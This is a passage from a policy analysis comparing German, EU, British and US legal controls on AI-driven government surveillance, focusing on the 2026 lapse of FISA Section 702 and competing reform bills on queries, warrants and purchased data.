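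How intrusive an analysis is depends as much on the method as on the amount of data. An open-ended search for suspicious patterns is more intrusive than looking up a known suspect's name in a few files, especially if the software rates how dangerous people are. The court singled out self-learning systems because they may develop patterns that officers cannot follow. Legislators can make a power less intrusive by excluding, for example, witnesses' data or material from bugged homes.

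Both laws allowed analysis to help prevent listed serious crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger, and they put few limits on the data or methods police could use. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023. It required legislatures to set the main limits and allowed the police to work out the details, provided they document and publish them.

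### What followed in Germany

Hesse rewrote its law in the summer of 2023. Bavaria passed a law for its own Palantir system in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025. The ruling made states legislate in more detail but did not end this kind of policing. The Society for Civil Rights, which had helped bring the original case, challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025, arguing that it still allowed too much.

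In October 2024, Germany's upper house blocked a bill that would have given federal police automated analysis powers. That month the Constitutional Court also limited the data available for such analysis. It struck down a rule that let police keep information about accused people in a shared national system without adequate reason to expect they would need it later.

German courts can push legislatures to write rules, but each new statute may bring another lawsuit. German states needed a valid law before police could analyze the data, whereas American agencies can often proceed unless a law prohibits it.

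### A limit on self-learning software

The European Union's highest court has limited the methods of analysis more directly. Airlines send passenger records to police units, whose software compares them with databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice required officials to set those criteria in advance and ruled out machine learning systems that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human review.

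The court had evidence that when officials checked the people the software had flagged in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six had been matched incorrectly. It therefore insisted that a person review each match before anyone acts on it.

The court also worried that nobody might be able to explain why an opaque program had flagged someone, which would make the result hard to challenge. This concern applies even to a language model that an agency never retrains, though the ban might not cover such a model because its criteria stay the same.

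### What each system controls

| | Data set | Search | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British dataset warrants | Minister and judge approve keeping and examining it | Staff apply listed purposes | No separate approval; inspectors may examine it | Rules on storage and disclosure |
| *Big Brother Watch* | Independent body approves interception | Approval covers types of search term; internal check for named people | Little direct control | Limits on keeping and sharing |
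| German ruling | Statute limits which police files go in | Required danger rises with intrusion | Statute limits what the software may do | Tied to the threat that justified it |
| EU passenger ruling | Fixed list of passenger details | Criteria set in advance | No self-adjusting criteria without human review | A person checks each match first |

The differences matter most when an agency changes its software but not its data. Suppose it has lawfully bought a year of location records and replaces a map search with a model that scores everyone for signs of extremism. A British dataset warrant could remain valid if the purposes were the same, and the change might not come up until the next inspection or renewal. Under the German ruling, police would need a statute that allowed such scoring and, because it is so intrusive, facts pointing to a specific danger.

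The German approach is better suited to AI for that reason, but it relies heavily on legislators to anticipate methods and on police to judge whether the danger is specific enough. British judges see the actual data set and can refuse to allow its use. Neither system requires a judge to see a model's measured error rate before officials act on its results.

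## What the proposed reforms would cover

German legislatures wrote new rules for police software because a court had struck down the old ones. In the United States, surveillance law was on the agenda because Section 702 would expire unless Congress renewed it by April 20, 2026. The office of Representative Lofgren, a sponsor of the broadest reform bill, called the deadline a chance to rewrite surveillance laws that had not kept up with AI and commercial data sales.

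### How Section 702 lapsed

House Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. OPB's *House extends surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported that both failed on April 17 and that the House settled for an extension to April 30. On April 29 it passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. According to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), 42 Democrats voted for the bill and 22 Republicans voted against it, so it would have failed without Democratic support.

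The Senate declined to take up the House bill. Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026) had named an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency as one likely obstacle. Congress instead passed a second short extension, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That extension expired on June 12, after members of both parties had helped defeat further attempts at a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

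*The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that collection continues because existing court approvals and orders to companies stay in force until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval lasts until March 17, 2027. A company could ask the FISA Court to cancel its order before then, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that people on all sides expect such challenges to fail. The court ruled in 2008 that it could enforce orders issued under an earlier surveillance law even after that law had expired.

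If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target. The court issues only a few hundred of those a year, so most of the collection will probably stop. The government might not be able to target the engineer in the earlier example at all, because knowing about missile parts does not make someone an agent of a foreign power.

Guariglia and EFF would accept that result if Congress refuses to add a warrant rule. The risk is that the government could continue the surveillance under an executive order, where no court would review it. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. But an executive order could not easily replace the orders to American companies, since those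 would be subject to the rules for individual FISA orders.

In November the Attorney General and the directors of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) argues that they want to act before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the program, takes over. *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that advocacy groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of such bills. Negotiators had not settled the question by November 18, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described it as open on December 4.

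### The House renewal

The three-year bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would keep the current definition of a query and mostly add people to check the FBI's searches for information about Americans. An FBI lawyer would have to approve each search, and a supervisor's approval would no longer be enough. Every month, a civil liberties officer in the intelligence director's office would read the written reasons for the searches and send doubtful cases to an inspector general. FBI staff who knowingly and willfully broke the rules on these searches could go to prison for up to five years, as could anyone who lied about following the rules.

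The bill also has a section headed "Fourth Amendment requirement", which forbids agencies to target Americans under Section 702 and directs them to seek a court order instead. Representative Jerrold Nadler rightly objected that this restates existing law and misses the point, since the dispute is about searching messages the government already has. The new checks would also depend on the FBI recognizing a search as one about an American. If the FBI did not label a request for "people who helped the engineer" as a search about an American, the civil liberties officer would never see it.

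Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported the bill "with some reluctance" after proposing a stronger version. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026), would require a FISA Court order before the FBI could read the results of a search for a specific American. The judge would have to find that the results were reasonably likely to include foreign intelligence, but would not need to find probable cause. The court would have five business days to decide. An FBI lawyer could skip the court for threats to life, serious cyber threats, or "significant and time sensitive" threats to national security, and the FBI would report those cases to the court each month.

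An analyst must already meet a similar standard to run the search, so the judge would mainly check the FBI's reasoning. That check would still be useful because the FBI has often reasoned badly. But the exception for national security threats is broad, and an FBI lawyer would decide when it applied.

Another U.S. House amendment, from Andy Biggs of Arizona, would forbid officials from even running a search for an American without a warrant, unless an exception applied. A third, from John Rose of Tennessee, would require an inspector general to review the FBI's filter. Himes complained that House leaders had not let members consider his amendment or a range of other ideas.

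### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

The broadest proposal is S. 4082, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Democrats Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren and Republicans Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. It would renew Section 702 until April 2030 but require a judge's approval before officials read the messages of "covered persons", meaning US persons and anyone believed to be in the United States. It would therefore protect the Ohio student even if the student were a foreigner on a visa.

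The bill would still define a query as the use of "terms" to retrieve information, but it adds that the search can be automated and that searching within earlier results counts too. This would settle the argument over the FBI's filter. A query is a "covered query" if it uses a term associated with a covered person, or if a significant purpose of the query is to retrieve information about one. The purpose test covers a request for "Americans who helped the engineer", although the request names nobody. It may not cover "people who helped the engineer" if the analyst says she expected to find foreigners.

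Officials could run a covered query without a warrant, but to open the messages it returned, they would need a FISA order or a criminal warrant, both of which require probable cause. The exceptions are an imminent threat of death or serious injury, consent, and defense against cyberattacks. After using the emergency or cyber exception, officials would have 14 days to explain its use to the FISA Court and Congress.

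The warrant rule covers the content of messages and anything else that police would need a warrant to obtain. The sponsors' summary, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Lee, 2026), confirms that officials could still read metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, without a warrant. Software would therefore still have a good deal of data to analyze. GCHQ wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism while using records of who contacted whom.

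A record-keeping clause in the bill could matter more for AI than the definition does, because it covers automated "accesses" as well as automated queries and attributes them to the official who caused them. A judge could read this to mean that when a model opens the student's email, the analyst has opened it. The agency would then need a warrant before the model read the results of a covered query. The bill does not define "access", so the government could argue for a narrower reading.

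Agencies could not use information that officials had opened unlawfully, or evidence derived from it, in any investigation or trial. The Attorney General could make an exception to prevent death or serious injury. Prosecutors would have to tell defendants about surveillance if the government would not originally have obtained the evidence without it. That should include cases that began with a model's tip. Under the bill, people who regularly exchange foreign intelligence information with foreigners abroad could also sue more easily.

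The bill would apply the same warrant rule to intelligence collected outside FISA, including the overseas collection that no court now reviews. It would also end the practice of keeping unread Section 702 messages about Americans for more than five years for intelligence reasons. A message could still be kept if someone had evaluated it and found foreign intelligence in it. The bill does not specify whether a model's label would count as an evaluation.

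### A wider definition of a query

On June 10, two days before the lapse, Wyden introduced a shorter bill that would have extended Section 702 for nine months. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *To implement reforms relating to foreign intelligence surveillance authorities* (2026), never mentions AI, but its definition of a query fits AI better than any other. A query would be the use of "any technique, whether manual or automated, to detect or retrieve" information in the stored data. The definition excludes a person reading messages already retrieved but has no such exclusion for software.

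A model that ranks everyone overnight may use no search term and show nothing to anyone, but it does detect information. Under this wording, the FISA Court would find it hard to treat the ranking as mere processing. The wording might also cover too much. An index that labels messages by subject arguably detects information too, so it might need the written reason that the bill requires for every query. The log must also list "each term used", which is odd for a technique that may use none.

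The bill is stricter about emergencies. The FISA Court would have seven days after receiving the FBI's explanation to decide whether the emergency was real.

| Proposal | What counts as a query | What must happen before officials read an American's messages | Consequence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| House renewal | Using terms to retrieve messages, as now | An FBI lawyer approves an FBI search | Prison for willful violations |
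| Himes amendment | As now | FISA Court finds that the FBI's results probably include foreign intelligence | Court may act on misuse of the exceptions |
| S. 4082 | Using terms, including automatically or within earlier results | A judge finds probable cause | Agencies cannot use the information |
| Wyden's June bill | Any technique to detect or retrieve information | A judge finds probable cause | Agencies cannot use the information if the court rejects a claimed emergency |

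The table leaves out exceptions to the warrant requirement. These could matter as much as the standard, because an agent who can call most searches urgent will rarely need a judge's approval.

### Purchased data

S. 4082 includes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about Americans and people in the United States. The ban covers access and licensing fees as well as ordinary sales. It also covers data that doesn't name a person but could be linked back to one, and "derived data", which would probably include a broker's guess about someone's religion. Agencies could not avoid the ban by getting the data from another agency that had bought it.

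The bill sets no standard of proof for buying data, because no judge could approve the purchase. An agency that wanted the data would have to use the usual legal process to compel the company to produce it. Another part of the bill would require federal law enforcement to get a warrant for location data, however it obtained the data.

The exceptions cover whistleblower rewards, background checks with consent, and the reimbursement of companies that comply with a legal order. Agencies could also buy data, other than location or biometric data, that people had voluntarily made public, if every seller in the chain swore to its source. The hardest exception to enforce covers mixed data sets from which an agency cannot reasonably remove Americans' records. The agency would have to delete those records as it found them and design its searches to avoid them. A model that can work out which anonymous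 phones belong to Americans would help an agency comply, but using it would mean identifying those people.

If an agency broke the ban, it could not use the data or anything derived from it as evidence. It would have to destroy data it had improperly obtained from another agency.

The ban applies to law enforcement agencies, and a separate section, with its own exceptions, restricts intelligence agencies. An agency that is neither, such as a benefits agency, could apparently still buy location data. The act also limits searches of data an agency already has, but only searches for "particular" people. A request for everyone who visits a mosque on Fridays might therefore be outside that limit.

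### A bill that names AI

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would regulate what the Defense Department does with AI, regardless of where the data came from. The department could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". It also could not use AI solely to monitor people's exercise of their constitutional rights.

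This is the only one of these bills that would directly restrict profiling whether or not it involved search terms or purchased data. The bill would cover the NSA as part of the Defense Department, so using a model to rank everyone in the Section 702 data would presumably break the rule if it meant profiling people in Ohio without a reason specific to each of them. But the bill would not cover the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and it would not protect Americans abroad.

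The bill does not define a query or set a standard of proof beyond that one phrase. It does not require a judge's approval or a record of each profile, and it provides no remedy for people the department unlawfully profiles. Its rules for autonomous weapons are much stricter. Before waiving the limits on such a weapon, the Defense Secretary would have to certify that it was no more likely to go wrong than trained human operators. Congress could require a similar test before the department acted on a model's profile of someone.

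### State laws

S. 4082 would leave state and local police free to collect records as they do now. Agencies that bought data through interstate commerce or with federal money would have to publish what they spent, the kinds of data they bought and an estimate of how many people it covered. Federal agencies could not obtain from local police any data they could not have bought themselves.

Some states have set limits. Montana passed a law in 2025 that restricts its agencies from buying sensitive data, including precise location, without a warrant or similar authority. Utah adopted a warrant requirement for geofence data in 2023, and applicants must warn the judge that the results may include people uninvolved in the crime. These laws do not stop a federal agency from buying the same data or seeking its own geofence warrant. In their summary, the sponsors of S. 4082, a federal bill, describe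 a ban on using only a subpoena to identify unknown customers, but no ban on reverse warrants.

### Five cases

The table compares present practice with S. 4082, and mentions other bills only where they would change the answer.

| Case | Judge now | Judge under the proposals | Record under the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst searches Section 702 data for a named American | None for the search, under the FISA Court's rules | Before the analyst opens messages; none for metadata | Terms, date, analyst and reason, with a separate entry for opening messages |
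| An analyst asks a model to list people in that data who fit a description | None | Before anyone opens messages, if finding covered persons was a significant purpose; otherwise none | Terms and reason, but not necessarily the model's answer or what it read |
| An agency buys location data and infers religion | None, on the agencies' view of the law | No judge can approve a banned purchase; law enforcement needs a warrant to get location data another way | The warrant file, but no required record of the inference |
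| An agency merges tax and benefit records to score people | None in advance | None in advance | Only what the tax and privacy laws already require |
| Software tracks people across public cameras | Usually none, though one federal judge has treated a plate lookup as a search | No clear rule for an agency's own cameras | No clear new requirement for an agency's own cameras |

In the second case, Wyden's June definition would make it much harder to argue that the model had only processed the data. It would still require a warrant only if a significant purpose was to find information about covered persons. If the Defense Department ran the model, Slotkin's bill would also require an individual reason for profiling anyone in the United States, though no judge would check that reason.

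The outcome in the camera case depends on who owns the cameras. S. 4082's ban on purchases covers access fees, so it could stop a federal agent from paying a private company to search its plate readings. It could also stop the agent from searching a local department's readings if the department had paid for them. The government might reply that the readings had become local government records, which the ban does not apply to. The Oklahoma deputy could continue as before because he works for a county.

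### The effect on investigations

Many of the most serious warnings are about losing the whole program. The three officials told Congress that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad, and Himes said losing the authority would be "devastating". S. 4082 would keep the program for four more years, so these warnings are a reason to renew it, but not to leave out a warrant rule.

The House debate was partly about whether the 2024 rules had made a warrant unnecessary. Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, said only 127 of 9,089 FBI searches for Americans had broken the rules in the year after they became law. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Trump had since removed the watchdogs who checked such figures. He added that even 99% compliance meant illegal access to thousands of Americans' data. Jordan's figures imply far fewer than thousands, unless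 many violations went uncounted, as the filter searches did.

Raskin had supported the 2024 law, which had no warrant rule, because he trusted the Biden administration to carry out its reforms. His change of mind is a fair argument for a warrant rule, since Congress cannot know who will run the FBI in three years.

Supporters expect the exceptions to prevent most harm to investigations, and Zoe Lofgren called the choice between security and constitutional rights "a false choice". Opponents' best reply is still that agents often search before they have probable cause. How much a warrant rule would hinder them depends on the bill. Take the man in Denver who once shared an apartment with a bomb-maker:

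- Under the House renewal, agents could read his messages once an FBI lawyer agreed that they were reasonably likely to contain foreign intelligence.
- Himes would have a judge decide nearly the same question within a week or so.
- S. 4082 would let agents search for his name and see whether he had written to the bomb-maker, and when, but they could not read the messages without more evidence or an exception.
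- Biggs would generally not let them run the search.

S. 4082's approach seems a reasonable compromise for a named suspect, because agents could use the metadata to decide whether to pursue the lead. But they might stop investigating a real threat because the dates of a few emails looked innocent.

### What a better definition could fix

Congress could close several of the gaps by rewriting the bills. It could adopt the June definition of a query but exempt translation and plain indexing. The warrant rule and the log could cover a model's conclusions about a person as well as the messages themselves. The purchase ban could apply to every federal agency, and its limit on searches could cover requests for groups as well as for particular people.

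No change to the definition would make warrants work for the benefits agency that scores 40 million people, because the agency has no evidence against most of them. Congress would have to regulate the scoring directly. Even if a judge approved access to the records, someone would still have to check whether the scores were right.

Foreigners abroad would also remain outside the warrant rule. Congress could protect them by statute, but the Section 702 bills are based on the premise that the government may collect their messages without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that searches about them would not need one either. If a model wrongly identified the engineer as an arms dealer, none of these bills would have required anyone to test the model first.
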